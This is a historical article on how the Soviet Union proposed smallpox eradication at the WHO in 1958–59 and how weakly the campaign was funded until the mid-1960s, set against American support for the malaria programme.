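# United States–Soviet cooperation in smallpox eradication during the Cold War

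## Smallpox and the World Health Organization before 1958

Smallpox was the first human disease that people deliberately eradicated. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, and it formally began in 1959, coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. The United States committed substantial money and staff to it only in the second half of the 1960s. The campaign ended the natural spread of the disease in October 1977. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), credits the Americans with much of the funding and the Soviets with most of the vaccine, and considers the campaign arguably the two powers' most successful collaboration of the Cold War.

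By 1958 the WHO had rejected one plan to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet Union had left the organisation and returned, and the United States was strongly backing the eradication of malaria.

### The disease

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, usually entered the body through the airways. Fever and aches came first, followed within a few days by a rash that was thickest on the face and limbs. Over about two weeks, the rash changed from flat spots to pus-filled blisters and then scabs. By Manela's account, the common form killed about a third of the people who caught it and left the survivors scarred and immune for life. A milder form, variola minor, killed few people, and countries that had only this form tended to give smallpox low priority among their health problems. Manela cites an estimate of 300 million smallpox deaths in the twentieth century, though he concedes that most occurred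 in places and periods with few reliable records.

Eradication means permanently ending natural transmission worldwide, after which routine vaccination can stop. It is a much harder goal than control, which only holds down the number of cases. Eradication was conceivable for smallpox because the disease had a combination of traits that no other human infection shares, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official WHO history that Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson, Isao Arita and two colleagues published in 1988.

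Variola had no known animal host, so once transmission between people stopped, the virus could not return from a source in nature. Yellow fever's animal hosts, by contrast, made eradicating it unrealistic. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* recounts how the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, resolved in 1915 to eradicate yellow fever and spent $13.8 million on the effort between 1916 and 1949. In 1932 researchers found definite evidence that wild animals in the jungle also carried the virus, where campaigns in the cities could not reach them.

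Only patients with the smallpox rash infected others, and only through close contact. People who caught the virus without falling visibly ill did not pass it on, and nobody carried it long term. Each generation of cases followed the last by ten to fourteen days, so epidemics built slowly. Villagers could recognise the rash as readily as health workers could. On this evidence, *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the official history's chapter on the later campaign, reduces control to little more than isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

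Edward Jenner, an English physician, showed in 1796 that material from cowpox, a related and much milder infection, protected people against smallpox. For the next 150 years, vaccinations often failed to take in warm countries because the ordinary liquid vaccine needed refrigeration. Scientists perfected a heat-stable vaccine in the 1920s, but laboratories found it hard to make and few countries used it. Around 1950 William Gebhardt, at a state laboratory in Michigan, prepared a new freeze-dried vaccine that kept its strength in heat without refrigeration. Trials in Peru gave excellent results. By the late 1950s a vaccine suited to the tropics was available, though not yet widely used.

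Smallpox was present wherever health services were limited. By the official history's estimate, in 1959 it was endemic, spreading continuously without new cases from abroad, in 59 countries and territories with 59 per cent of the world's people. Official reports for that year totalled 77,555 cases, a figure the WHO later raised to 96,571 and still considered incomplete.

Smallpox continued to harm countries that had eliminated it, because of importations (cases that travellers brought in from elsewhere). In 1947, a passenger on a bus from Mexico started an outbreak of nine cases in New York City. The city then vaccinated 6.3 million people in a month, six of whom died from complications of the vaccine.

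### How the WHO decides and pays

The WHO came into being on 7 April 1948, when 26 members of the United Nations had accepted its constitution, according to the *Yearbook of the United Nations*. *The World Health Organization*, a chapter of the 1957 yearbook, lists 85 full members and three associates by that year. Communist China was not among them.

The World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting at which every member state has one vote, sets WHO's policy. The Assembly chooses the states that name members of the Executive Board, a smaller body that meets twice a year and advises the Assembly. Board members serve in a personal capacity. The Director-General heads the staff. Six regional offices handle most dealings with individual countries, and each has its own elected director and committee of member states.

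The Assembly formally governed the organisation. However, as the official history's chapter on the later campaign explains, the Director-General drafted a very detailed budget that the Board and the Assembly seldom changed, and he could afterwards move money between programmes and countries. The Assembly could therefore pass a resolution unanimously with almost no effect on the organisation's work.

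The WHO's regular budget came from compulsory contributions assessed on every member state. Spending from it rose from $9.3 million in 1955 to $13.2 million in 1958. The organisation also received voluntary gifts of cash or goods such as vaccine, and governments could bypass it by giving bilateral aid directly to one another. The delegates who voted in the Assembly came mostly from health ministries, while separate development agencies usually held the money for voluntary contributions, and the ministries and agencies often did not communicate. The WHO could only try to persuade a country to start a programme, follow a plan or pay for one, because it had no power to compel it.

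The Americas were a partial exception. Their regional office, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, was older than the WHO, and under a 1949 agreement it kept the right to finance and run its own programmes. The United States was its largest contributor.

### The Soviet walkout and return

The Soviet Union was an early member of the WHO but barely took part. In February 1949 it sent the Director-General, Brock Chisholm of Canada, a telegram of withdrawal, and the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics, which held their own seats, sent identical ones. According to the *Wanganui Chronicle*'s *Russia Walks Out of Health Organisation* (1949), the Soviet government objected to a swollen administration with "expenses too heavy for member States to bear" and complained that the WHO's work against disease was poor. The New Zealand newspaper also cited a report that the three republics owed £87,500 towards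 a budget of £1 million, and that Moscow had never paid its subscription. Manela gives a more specific grievance, that too little of the WHO's money went to Eastern Europe.

Chisholm refused to accept the resignations. According to another press report, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations* (1949), he thought it was too early to judge an organisation that had been working for only a few months. The WHO constitution had no provision for leaving, so the organisation continued to count the Soviet Union and the allies that followed it out as members, and they could return without reapplying.

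Historians disagree about the date of the withdrawal. The official history and Manela both put it in 1948, while the Korean historian 노 (Roh, 2024) puts it in early 1949. The later date looks right, since newspapers reported the telegram as new in mid-February 1949.

The Soviet return to the WHO is harder to date because it happened in stages. In July 1955, a Soviet delegate announced at the United Nations Economic and Social Council in Geneva that his country would resume its activity in the WHO. A news agency dispatch headed *World Health Organisation* carried the announcement. The Soviet Union resumed active participation in 1957, and its first delegation to a World Health Assembly since the organisation's founding arrived in May 1958.

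Manela connects that delegation with peaceful coexistence, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's policy of competing with the West without war, including through international bodies. Similarly, the usual account, as Roh summarises it, is that the growing Cold War drove the Soviets out of the WHO and the political thaw after Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin brought them back. Roh doubts that this account gives the real reason they left. The decision to return also predates the thaw, since the 1955 announcement came months before the speech, but the thaw may explain how fully the Soviets took part once they were back.

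### The proposal that failed

While the Soviet Union was absent from the WHO, the organisation considered and rejected a proposal to eradicate smallpox. Director-General Brock Chisholm made the proposal in 1953, his last year in office, and asked for roughly $131,000 a year for five years. The WHO mostly answered requests from individual governments, and Chisholm wanted a programme that would show every member state the purpose of a world body. He chose smallpox because the disease concerned all of them.

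Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, spoke against the proposed smallpox campaign. They argued that smallpox was a regional or even a local problem and that too little was known about it. The British delegate called the problem vast and complicated, and warned that a campaign might be uneconomical and would not add to the organisation's prestige. A French motion to approve worldwide programmes in principle failed, and the Assembly referred the matter for study.

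Studying the proposal did not win it more support. Only the regional committee for the Americas showed any enthusiasm. Marcolino Candau of Brazil, who had succeeded Chisholm, wrote to all member states offering help with smallpox control. Most replied that they wanted none for the moment, and two asked for consultants. In May 1955 the Assembly settled for a short resolution urging governments to run smallpox campaigns "wherever necessary" as part of their ordinary health work. According to the official history, the Assembly had rejected eradication as unrealistic, and the idea then lay dormant for three years.

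It is unclear how much the American position determined the outcome. In a popular account, the Science History Institute writes that the United States found the project too expensive and complicated, and that the proposal languished without the support of either superpower. The first claim is consistent with the United States being one of the nine objectors. But the objectors also included countries where smallpox was rife, and the opposition hardly needed American leadership.

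In *Re-assessing the Foundations*, Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) dispute the view that a WHO campaign against smallpox was a dead idea. The first Assembly had named smallpox a priority in 1948, and the 1950 Assembly asked for smallpox control to be given more weight in the regular budget. Even after the doubts of 1954, there was enough agreement to call for further research and continued mass vaccination. Bhattacharya and Campani also distrust the official history, which two heads of the later campaign helped write. In their view, it draws selectively on the WHO's archives and gives too little credit to work done before 1967. Their caution is fair, but the two accounts of 1955 differ less than they seem to. National vaccination continued, but the Assembly dropped Chisholm's proposal for a common programme with its own money.

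The Americas did have such a programme. Fred Soper, the director of the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, had shown little interest in smallpox until the New York outbreak of 1947. He then saw that eradicating it would be a visible service to the United States, the Bureau's largest contributor, and in 1950 the countries of the region agreed to try. Before 1966 the Bureau never spent more than $75,000 a year on the effort, and it left vaccination to governments. Transmission had nonetheless stopped, or nearly stopped, everywhere in the region except Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador by the end of 1958. Neither the Soviet proposal of 1958 nor the debates on it mentioned any of this.

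### The malaria programme

In May 1955, the World Health Assembly dropped smallpox eradication and, at the same session, adopted malaria eradication with virtually no dissent. Malaria was a much harder target because mosquitoes carry it, there was no vaccine, and the cost was far higher.

The planners had DDT, an insecticide that stays poisonous for months on any surface it coats. Most malaria-carrying mosquitoes rest on a nearby wall after they bite. If the wall has DDT on it, they die before they can infect anyone else. In early results from the Venezuelan states with good death records, malaria mortality fell from a median of 173 per 100,000 people in 1941–1945 to 2 in 1949. In Greece, malaria did not return even when a shortage interrupted the spraying.

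The first scattered reports of mosquitoes that DDT did not kill appeared in 1951. Advocates of eradication took these as a reason to hurry, arguing that if resistance was going to spread, the only workable course was to eradicate malaria everywhere before it did. The 1955 resolution rests on this argument, but from the start the programme did not cover Africa south of the Sahara, where mosquitoes bred all year in many areas and health services were weakest.

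The United States was the malaria programme's chief government backer. It had given $60 million in bilateral aid for malaria control in the Americas between 1942 and 1957, and its aid agency and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, were the two principal donors to the worldwide effort. The Soviet Union took no part in launching the programme, as it was absent when the Assembly voted. Malaria quickly became the WHO's largest undertaking, taking up about a third of all the funds available to the WHO between 1955 and 1958.

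Each country followed much the same plan. Staff first mapped and numbered every house. Teams then sprayed the inside walls twice a year for three to five years. When cases fell below one per thousand people, spraying stopped and agents went from door to door taking blood samples from anyone who had had a fever. After three years without transmission, the final phase began and the ordinary health services took over. The planners believed they already had the tools and only had to administer the program, so they saw no need for research into other methods.

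Advocates of eradication tolerated little dissent. Wilbur Downs, who ran a small malaria project in Mexico, told a meeting at the country's health ministry that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and broke it down. By his own later account, Soper took him by the neck, shook him, and said that such talk was holding up eradication around the world. Downs's superiors soon closed his project.

The share of people in malarious areas whose local programme had reached one of the last two phases rose from 26 per cent in 1959 to 59 per cent in 1966, but most of the gains came in countries that were growing richer fast or where mosquitoes bred for only part of the year. A WHO expert committee that reviewed 42 national programmes at about that time found satisfactory progress in 12 and slow progress in 22. In the other eight, corrective measures had either failed or not been taken.

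Resistance to DDT was part of the problem, because the malaria strategy relied almost wholly on the insecticide and had few alternatives once it became less effective. The official history gives at least as much weight to the rigid plan, the neglect of research and costs that continued for years longer than budgeted. That diagnosis comes from men who went on to run smallpox eradication more flexibly, and some malaria specialists later blamed the smallpox campaign for diverting attention and money from malaria, starting in 1967. The committee's figures suggest that the malaria effort was in serious difficulty before then. The two main donors phased out their support between 1970 and 1973.

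Almost none of this was visible in May 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, presented a smallpox eradication plan to the World Health Assembly. By then, sixty-three countries were trying to eradicate malaria. The spraying was still in its early years, and hopes were high.

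## The Soviet proposal of 1958 and its motives

The Eleventh World Health Assembly opened in Minneapolis on 28 May 1958, after two days of ceremonies for the WHO's tenth anniversary. Delegates came from all 85 active member states, the largest attendance in the organisation's history, according to *Eleventh World Health Assembly*, a report of the time. Hubert Humphrey, a senator for Minnesota, had invited them to show American support for the WHO. The United States Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, presided.

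Zhdanov opened with a quotation chosen for the American setting, from an 1806 letter in which President Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner that "future nations will know by history only that the loathsome small-pox has existed". The WHO's minutes contain a clumsier version, with the phrases "this disgusting smallpox disease" and "ancient traditions". Manela presumes that translators had put Jefferson's words into Russian and then back into English.

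Zhdanov was 44, the son of a rural physician in eastern Ukraine. He graduated in medicine at Kharkiv in 1936. According to *Viktor Mikhailovich Zhdanov and the eradication of smallpox* (Popov, Capasso and Naraeva, 2022), he then worked on infectious disease in the south of the Soviet Union, including quarantine measures to keep infections from crossing the border. He wrote his doctoral thesis on infectious hepatitis and by 1948 headed an institute of epidemiology in Kharkiv. The same paper dates his move to the health ministry to 1950, while *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* puts him in charge of communicable disease control there from 1951. He was deputy minister from 1955 to 1960, then ran the Ivanovsky Institute of Virology in Moscow, where he trained many of the Soviet epidemiologists who served in the WHO campaign. He later had a link to Soviet weapons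 research.

Popular accounts give Viktor Zhdanov too much credit for earlier Soviet successes against disease. *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (Works in Progress, 2020) credits him with leading the campaigns that contained smallpox in the Soviet Union and Guinea worm, a parasite people swallow in drinking water, in the Central Asian republics. But the Soviet Union ended endemic smallpox in 1936, the year he graduated, and Guinea worm disappeared from Central Asia in 1932, when he was eighteen. He later used both successes as arguments for eradication.

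### What Zhdanov proposed

The Soviet government submitted Zhdanov's report in its own name. He argued that smallpox was as much a problem for countries that had eliminated it as for those that had not. He considered eradication possible in theory and took the results of national programmes as proof that it was possible in practice.

He planned to repeat the Soviet campaign elsewhere. Starting in 1959, every endemic country would make vaccination compulsory and use freeze-dried vaccine to vaccinate and revaccinate its people. Bhattacharya and Campani add that he wanted the WHO and national governments to share the cost of the vaccine and the vaccination teams.

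Zhdanov also suggested a supplement, the Leicester system. Health officers in the English town of Leicester developed it in the nineteenth century, when many residents refused compulsory vaccination. The officers identified cases quickly, required doctors to report them, isolated the patients, quarantined their contacts and disinfected their homes. Zhdanov's version included killing flies. According to the official history, he offered the system as a way to speed up the programme, whereas Manela describes it as a substitute for places where compulsory vaccination was not feasible. The system was secondary in his plan, but it resembles surveillance and containment, the method of finding outbreaks and vaccinating around them that later proved much more important than vaccinating everyone.

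The Soviet proposal's two documents gave different timetables. In his report, Zhdanov wrote that the world could be rid of smallpox "within the next ten years", but the draft resolution that the Soviet delegation put before the Assembly allowed four to five. Under the resolution, laboratories would prepare the vaccine and countries would train vaccinators between 1958 and 1960. Mass vaccination in the main endemic areas would take place in 1959 and 1960, and further rounds in 1961 and 1962 would complete the eradication. Manela reconciles the two figures by suggesting that Zhdanov expected smallpox to be "practically eradicated" as a public health problem in five years and gone completely in ten. That is a reasonable reading, but the draft resolution contained only the shorter period, which several delegates thought too optimistic.

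The Soviet Union backed the plan with a gift of 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine. Sources disagree on whether it promised this amount once or every year. The official history mentions 25 million doses without suggesting that the gift would recur, as do Bhattacharya and Campani. Popov and colleagues assign the doses to the first year. Manela, citing the Executive Board's resolution on the gift, calls the donation annual. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls it annual.

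Later figures suggest that the Soviet Union offered 25 million doses once, not every year. In 1962 the WHO Director-General reported that five countries together had donated 34 million doses, whereas four yearly Soviet gifts alone would have totalled 100 million. His count may have left out vaccine that the Soviet Union gave directly to other governments, so Moscow could still have promised a larger amount and delivered part of it that way.

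### From the March draft to the 1958 resolution

Bhattacharya and Campani have established from the WHO's archives that the Soviet government shared a first version of the proposal with supporters at headquarters on 6 March 1958, almost three months before the Assembly opened. This version recommended that the Director-General create a special section at headquarters to help member states with smallpox control. WHO staff generally supported the coming resolution, but the final version, which the Soviet delegation submitted on 6 June, omitted this recommendation. The WHO had no dedicated smallpox unit until the mid-1960s.

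The American press noticed the plan at once. Science News' *Russia Asks War on Smallpox* (1958) appeared in the weekly's 7 June issue, dated one day after the proposal was tabled. The issue had probably gone to press earlier, so the outline of the proposal was presumably public before its final wording.

The Assembly's Committee on Programme and Budget debated the text on 11 and 12 June. The delegates of Ecuador and the Netherlands said smallpox eradication was as important as malaria eradication and perhaps more feasible. Sudan's delegate said only the WHO could perform the task, because its officials could coordinate work on both sides of a border. The delegates of Ecuador and Vietnam reminded the committee of major outbreaks in 1957 and 1958.

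The Australian and Swiss delegates were more cautious. They pointed to the scale of the resources a worldwide campaign would need, and wanted the Assembly to withhold formal approval until every endemic country had committed its share. Ireland and New Zealand responded to these concerns with amendments requiring the Director-General to first collect information on the plan's financial, administrative and technical implications. The committee accepted the amended plan unanimously.

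In the resulting resolution, WHA11.54, the Assembly asked the Director-General to study a programme "having as its objective the eradication of smallpox" and to report to the Executive Board. His study was to cover, among other things, why smallpox persisted in some areas despite repeated vaccination campaigns and how to avoid the complications of vaccination. The Assembly also recommended much of the Soviet timetable, advising governments to vaccinate the population of the main endemic countries in 1959 and 1960 and return to any remaining pockets in 1961 and 1962. It adopted the proposal for compulsory vaccination only in part, asking countries that already had it to continue it during the campaign but not asking others to introduce it.

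Zhdanov's report did not mention the Assembly's earlier debates on smallpox, but the adopted text lists eight previous decisions of the Assembly and the Executive Board, including the modest resolution of 1955.

On 16 and 17 June the Executive Board accepted the Soviet vaccine and 2 million doses of the older, glycerol-preserved liquid vaccine from Cuba. It also provided for a special account to hold voluntary gifts of money or vaccine for smallpox eradication, and agreed to credit donated vaccine at the value the donor government reported. No international standard for vaccines yet existed, and at the suggestion of Milton Siegel, an Assistant Director-General, the Board required the Director-General to ensure that the vaccine was of acceptable quality.

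### Why the delegates agreed

Five years after the Assembly balked at Chisholm's plan, virtually every delegate who spoke endorsed the idea of worldwide eradication. According to Bhattacharya and Campani, the historian Nancy Stepan attributes the vote to a general eagerness to welcome the Soviet Union back into the WHO. CSIS gives the same explanation.

Bhattacharya and Campani reply that the archives show a more complicated picture. Soviet officials had prepared the ground for months. They made a substantive case and admitted that heavy spending on surveillance and prevention had not stopped infected travellers from crossing their borders. Delegates responded with arguments about feasibility and resources, and two of them changed the text. This suggests that the delegates took the proposal seriously and were not merely being polite to a returning member.

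The reply shows that the delegates took the proposal seriously, but goodwill may also have made them readier to agree. Diplomats seldom record such motives in the minutes. The amendments had also made the proposal very cheap to approve. Chisholm had asked for a fixed annual sum, whereas the delegates of 1958 were approving a study, some advice to governments and the acceptance of free vaccine. Goodwill explains less well why the Assembly voted unanimously for eradication the following year, when it knew the estimated cost.

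Works in Progress conflates the Assembly's votes of 1958 and 1959, and dates the vote for a global campaign to 1958. Bhattacharya and Campani also date the programme to 1958, while the official history dates the commitment to 1959. The text of the 1958 resolution supports the later date, because it requested a study rather than committing to a campaign.

### The price of eradication

Marcolino Candau, the Director-General, sent member states a questionnaire about their smallpox, their vaccination services and the resources they could commit. According to Bhattacharya and Campani, fifty replied, including some without endemic smallpox. The official history mentions replies from only 20 countries. Either way, the replies left large gaps, and Candau called some of his findings incomplete, especially those on money.

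His report went to the Executive Board in January 1959 and to the Twelfth World Health Assembly that May. He estimated that 977 million people lived in endemic areas and that vaccinating all of them, at ten cents each, would cost about $97.7 million. The estimate omitted the People's Republic of China, which was not a WHO member. It also used the same rate for cities and scattered villages, despite the differences between vaccinating them.

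Candau also set a target. He wrote that it was "generally agreed" that a country could eradicate smallpox by successfully vaccinating or revaccinating 80 per cent of its people within four to five years. This did not settle the Assembly's question from the year before about places where the disease had survived repeated campaigns. By his own figures, about 195 million people would still lack a successful vaccination even if the target were met everywhere.

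The economic argument for the programme was that paying once for eradication would end the recurring cost of control. While smallpox persisted anywhere, even countries free of it had to keep vaccinating each new generation, revaccinating adults and checking travellers. In its 1958 resolution, the Assembly stated that the world already spent more on controlling smallpox than it would cost to eradicate it. P. M. Kaul, the Indian Assistant Director-General who presented Candau's report, promised that "heavy annual expenditure by individual countries would become unnecessary".

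According to CSIS, the United States was free of smallpox but still paying $15–20 million a year to control it when it joined the campaign in the 1960s. At that rate, it would spend the $97.7 million in five to seven years.

The difficulty was that each endemic country was to finance and run its own campaign, while other countries would save the most from eradication. Candau expected the cost to be "appreciably higher" than what the endemic countries' governments had budgeted for smallpox. The WHO would provide advice, training and some coordination. For its headquarters, Candau requested one full-time medical officer, eighteen months of consultants' time a year, a conference, two training courses and the cost of distributing vaccine.

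The WHO's smallpox budget, including money from the Pan American organisation and a small sum from UNICEF, was $144,532 for 1958, $157,039 for 1959 and $190,640 for 1960. The three-year total of $492,211 was half of one per cent of the estimated cost of vaccination. Slightly less than half of this money came from the WHO's regular budget.

| Region | Estimated cost of vaccination | WHO smallpox budget, 1958–60 |
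|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | $54,148,400 | $49,696 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | $16,305,900 | $81,885 |
| Africa | $12,810,200 | $18,420 |
| Americas | $10,522,900 | $303,810 |
| Western Pacific | $3,955,500 | $0 |
| Work across regions | – | $38,400 |
| Total | $97,742,900 | $492,211 |

The money was also badly distributed. South-East Asia, which included India, accounted for more than half of the estimated cost but received a tenth of the budget. The Americas received over 60 per cent, most of it for a single programme in Haiti that combined smallpox with yaws, a bacterial infection of the skin and bones. Candau's report contained both the estimate and the budget, but no delegate remarked on the gap between them, and nobody asked for voluntary contributions to fill it.

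### The 1959 resolution

Zhdanov was more confident at the 1959 Assembly than he had been in Minneapolis. He announced that the Soviet Union made 100 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year and could make three times as many. He said smallpox could be gone in two to three years with enough effort. Even at the higher rate, Soviet laboratories would have needed more than three years to make one dose for each person in Candau's figure of 977 million, although other countries also made vaccine. Several delegates spoke in support, but the American delegation said nothing.

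Only the South African delegate questioned whether worldwide eradication was feasible. He could not judge this without knowing the exact situation in every other country, but he supported the resolution anyway.

In resolution WHA12.54, the Assembly stressed "the urgency of achieving world-wide eradication" and recommended that every country with smallpox organise an eradication programme as soon as possible, using a potent and stable vaccine. It asked the Director-General to urge these countries to do so, give them technical advice, provide for the work in future budgets and report on their progress. It also adopted Candau's 80 per cent target.

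The operative clauses set no deadline and do not mention reporting cases or containing outbreaks, the measures Zhdanov had proposed to supplement mass vaccination. The promised saving was also smaller. In 1958 the Assembly had raised the prospect of making vaccination redundant, but in 1959 it said only that countries could lighten the burden by vaccinating less often once they "considered" eradication accomplished.

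### Soviet motives

Protection against imported smallpox is the best documented motive. Zhdanov wrote that because of the endemic countries, the others had to "make considerable efforts and spend large sums on vaccinating and revaccinating". Citing Soviet figures that Burgasov published in 1968, the official history records 537 cases in the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1957. It attributes the continuing problem, which was worst in the Central Asian republics, to importations from Afghanistan and Iran.

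The published total averages about 67 cases a year. Manela and CSIS both write of hundreds annually, which could be right only if the published total is badly incomplete. CSIS also says the cases came from "neighbors India and Pakistan", although neither country bordered the Soviet Union. The cases themselves were a small burden for so large a country. Keeping the whole population immune because of them cost more, and Zhdanov stressed this expense.

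An outbreak in Moscow soon showed that the danger extended beyond the southern border. A Soviet traveller returned from India with smallpox at the end of 1959 and died before doctors recognised the disease. According to Popov and colleagues, 46 people caught it and three died, and the authorities imposed a quarantine and vaccinated the city's population. The outbreak came too late to have prompted either resolution, but it was the kind of event Zhdanov had warned of.

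The Soviet government's offers of help against smallpox look more like an effort to win friends in Asia and Africa than to protect itself. By January 1959 it had offered help to Burma, Cambodia, Ghana, Guinea, India, Indonesia, Iraq and Pakistan. Afghanistan and Iran, the two countries from which the infection was arriving, were not among them, though Moscow may have had separate arrangements with both. Even so, a government concerned only with its borders would have had little reason to approach Ghana or Guinea.

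The idea came from Zhdanov's own interest in eradication. According to the official history, the initiative "originated with Professor Zhdanov himself". From 1951 he was looking for other infections that the Soviet Union could eliminate as it had smallpox and Guinea worm, because he reasoned that a larger effort for a few years would save money later. A study he published with V. D. Timakov in 1952 is contemporary Soviet evidence of this interest, but it does not show why his government adopted the plan. As a deputy minister, Zhdanov could develop the idea himself, but he needed superiors who saw some use in it to send it to the Assembly as a state proposal with an offer of 25 million doses.

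The Soviets had reason to be proud of their record against smallpox. Lenin signed a decree in 1919 making vaccination compulsory, and the country ended endemic smallpox in 1936. According to Manela, this success became a source of legitimacy for the regime. His source is a book on the control of infectious disease that Zhdanov published in Moscow in 1959, so the pride is well attested in Soviet writing. The idea that this pride helped to motivate the proposal is an inference, though an easy one. Zhdanov gave the Soviet campaign a prominent place in his report, but he would have needed to do so even without this motive, because it was his best evidence that a large and varied country could stop transmission.

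The link that Manela draws with peaceful coexistence is also an inference. The timing fits, but he quotes no Soviet document that connects the policy with smallpox. He relies on a study by the historian Javed Siddiqi to place the delegation in the history of Soviet relations with the WHO.

Manela also notes that the Soviet Union had worked with foreign health bodies long before Khrushchev. The League of Nations helped it suppress a typhus epidemic after the First World War, and cooperation on public health continued through the 1920s, although Moscow did not join the League until 1934. This history is a reason for caution in attributing the smallpox plan to peaceful coexistence, which better explains why a Soviet delegation was in Minneapolis at all.

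The most political interpretation is that Moscow wanted to take the initiative from the United States. Manela writes, again citing Siddiqi, that Soviet officials regarded the American-backed malaria programme with suspicion, as a bid for influence in the developing world. His own conclusion from this is that the smallpox proposal was "a Soviet move to seize the initiative". CSIS likewise describes the proposal as a challenge to American influence in the WHO.

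Zhdanov was studying disease elimination by 1952, three years before the World Health Assembly adopted malaria eradication, which suggests that rivalry was not the origin of the plan. Rivalry is more convincing as a reason for the government to back him. A smallpox campaign would give the Soviet Union credit for a worldwide health programme, using a vaccine it could make in quantity and a method it had already tried. This motive is compatible with wanting fewer infected travellers from Afghanistan.

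American officials certainly saw the matter in terms of the two programmes. A briefing paper for Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959 recommended citing the malaria programme as proof of American support for the WHO and welcoming further Soviet support for such work. The paper is evidence of how Washington wanted to answer the Soviet initiative, but not of what Moscow had intended by it.

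## The programme without American support, 1959–1964

Between 1959 and 1964, the WHO, its Pan American office and a United Nations technical assistance fund spent about $702,000 on smallpox eradication. Candau had estimated that vaccinating everyone in the endemic countries would cost $97.7 million. The table combines the yearly accounts in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* with the dates when the WHO posted full-time smallpox advisers abroad.

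| Year | Spending | Full-time advisers in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $64,097 | 0 |
| 1960 | $93,072 | 0 |
| 1961 | $76,118 | 0 |
| 1962 | $168,404 | 1 |
| 1963 | $147,576 | 2 |
| 1964 | $152,952 | 3 |

Manela gives the annual budget as $100,000 to $200,000, which is right from 1962 but too high for the first three years. These sums exclude donated vaccine, whose declared value per dose varied widely. Britain's 4 million doses were recorded at $224,000 and the Soviet Union's 25 million at $285,000.

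In May 1962, with the Soviet health minister S. V. Kurashov presiding, the Assembly approved a working budget of $29,956,000 for 1963. This was $5.1 million more than in 1962, according to *World Health Organization* (1963), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. The increase was more than thirty times what the smallpox programme received in 1963.

Little of the money went where the disease was worst. The director of the WHO's South-East Asia office called India's vaccination programme "the largest and most important in the whole world". Yet the accounts list no spending on projects in India until 1964, when it received $6,924, compared with $63,525 for Ecuador in 1962 alone.

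In Geneva, one medical officer and a secretary coordinated the programme from within the Virus Diseases unit, while the leprosy unit had five professional staff and the malaria division had 28. When the medical officer left in June 1963, a colleague took over smallpox part-time. Manela counts four field staff. This matches the number in 1964 if a part-time adviser in Nepal is included, but the programme had no field staff in its first three years. According to the official history, none of the programmes with WHO advisers made significant progress. Bolivia stayed free of smallpox, but it already had no cases when its adviser arrived.

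### What the United States withheld

The American delegation said nothing about the Soviet plan at the 1958 and 1959 Assemblies. Manela infers from the September 1959 briefing paper for Khrushchev's visit that Washington wanted the Soviets to show their enthusiasm for health cooperation by joining the malaria programme. The lines he quotes are milder than this and contain no objection to a smallpox campaign, though they suggest that Washington preferred Soviet help with a programme the United States already led.

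The special account for voluntary gifts is firmer evidence of American reluctance. The official history lists 18 countries that gave money or vaccine between 1958 and 1966, including Monaco and Nepal, but not the United States. The Soviet Union gave no cash either. By the end of 1963 the account had received $7,880 in cash, all from Kuwait, Morocco and Cyprus.

The Americans did more outside the WHO. In 1958 Alexander Langmuir led a team of American health officers to a large smallpox outbreak in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Langmuir had founded the epidemic service of the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American government's disease control agency in Atlanta. According to *CDC and The Smallpox Crusade* (Ogden, 1987), the agency's main task there was to check the data reaching the central government. The United States also gave bilateral aid to smallpox programmes in Bolivia, India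 and Iran.

According to the official history, American policy in 1965 was that the WHO should provide only advice and technical assistance, while supplies should come through other United Nations agencies, bilateral aid or voluntary gifts. Such a policy would explain a refusal to pay for the campaign through the WHO's regular budget, regardless of who had proposed it, but not the lack of a voluntary gift.

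American experts began to favour smallpox eradication before their government did. Manela found in the Public Health Service's files that by 1962 several experts it had consulted ranked smallpox as the best candidate for worldwide eradication.

### The Soviet complaints

According to Manela, Soviet delegates complained every year about the slow progress and contrasted it with the large sums going to malaria. In 1960 their representative questioned the accuracy of the figures in the Director-General's report and asked for special surveys. In 1961 V. N. Butrov went through the WHO's annual report region by region and found that only the chapter on the Eastern Mediterranean dealt with smallpox at all seriously, while those on Africa and the Americas did not mention it.

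The following year S. S. Marennikova asked for a special budget allocation and regretted that the WHO had not taken up all the Soviet offers of specialists in vaccination and research. Kaul, the Assistant Director-General, replied that the programme did not particularly need experts, and that the main difficulty was finding enough vaccinators and organising the campaigns. His answer was reasonable for the endemic countries, but it did not explain why the WHO had only one doctor to coordinate the work.

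After Zhdanov pressed the matter at the Executive Board, the WHO made its first attempt to establish where smallpox was endemic, almost four years after voting for eradication. Its 1963 report listed 44 endemic countries. Of these, 14 were conducting eradication programmes, 22 had programmes only on paper and eight had done nothing. Zhdanov told the Assembly that smallpox eradication was perhaps "the only programme that could really be completed".

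Soviet criticism was sharper by 1965, when M. A. Akhmeteli said that malaria eradication seemed to have been the WHO's "favourite daughter", whereas smallpox had been treated "rather as a foster child". He added that his government would support any concrete proposal to speed up the work, but that it wanted "a real programme". The complaint was no longer only a Soviet one, as the British delegate, Sir George Godber, agreed that progress had been poor.

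### Attempts to use the regular budget

In 1961 Peru made the first attempt to secure separate funding for smallpox eradication. Its delegate, Carlos Quirós, pointed out that the proposed budget contained no specific sum for the work and submitted a resolution calling for one. He wanted a defined worldwide programme like the one for malaria. Candau said he did not see what purpose a separate allocation would serve.

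According to Bhattacharya and Campani, W. A. Karunaratne of Ceylon, who chaired the meeting, noted that the Assembly had just committed funds to malaria for the next three years. He also passed on concerns that smallpox would require larger contributions from member states. Peru withdrew its draft, and the Assembly adopted a text that called it urgent to speed up the programme and appealed for voluntary contributions.

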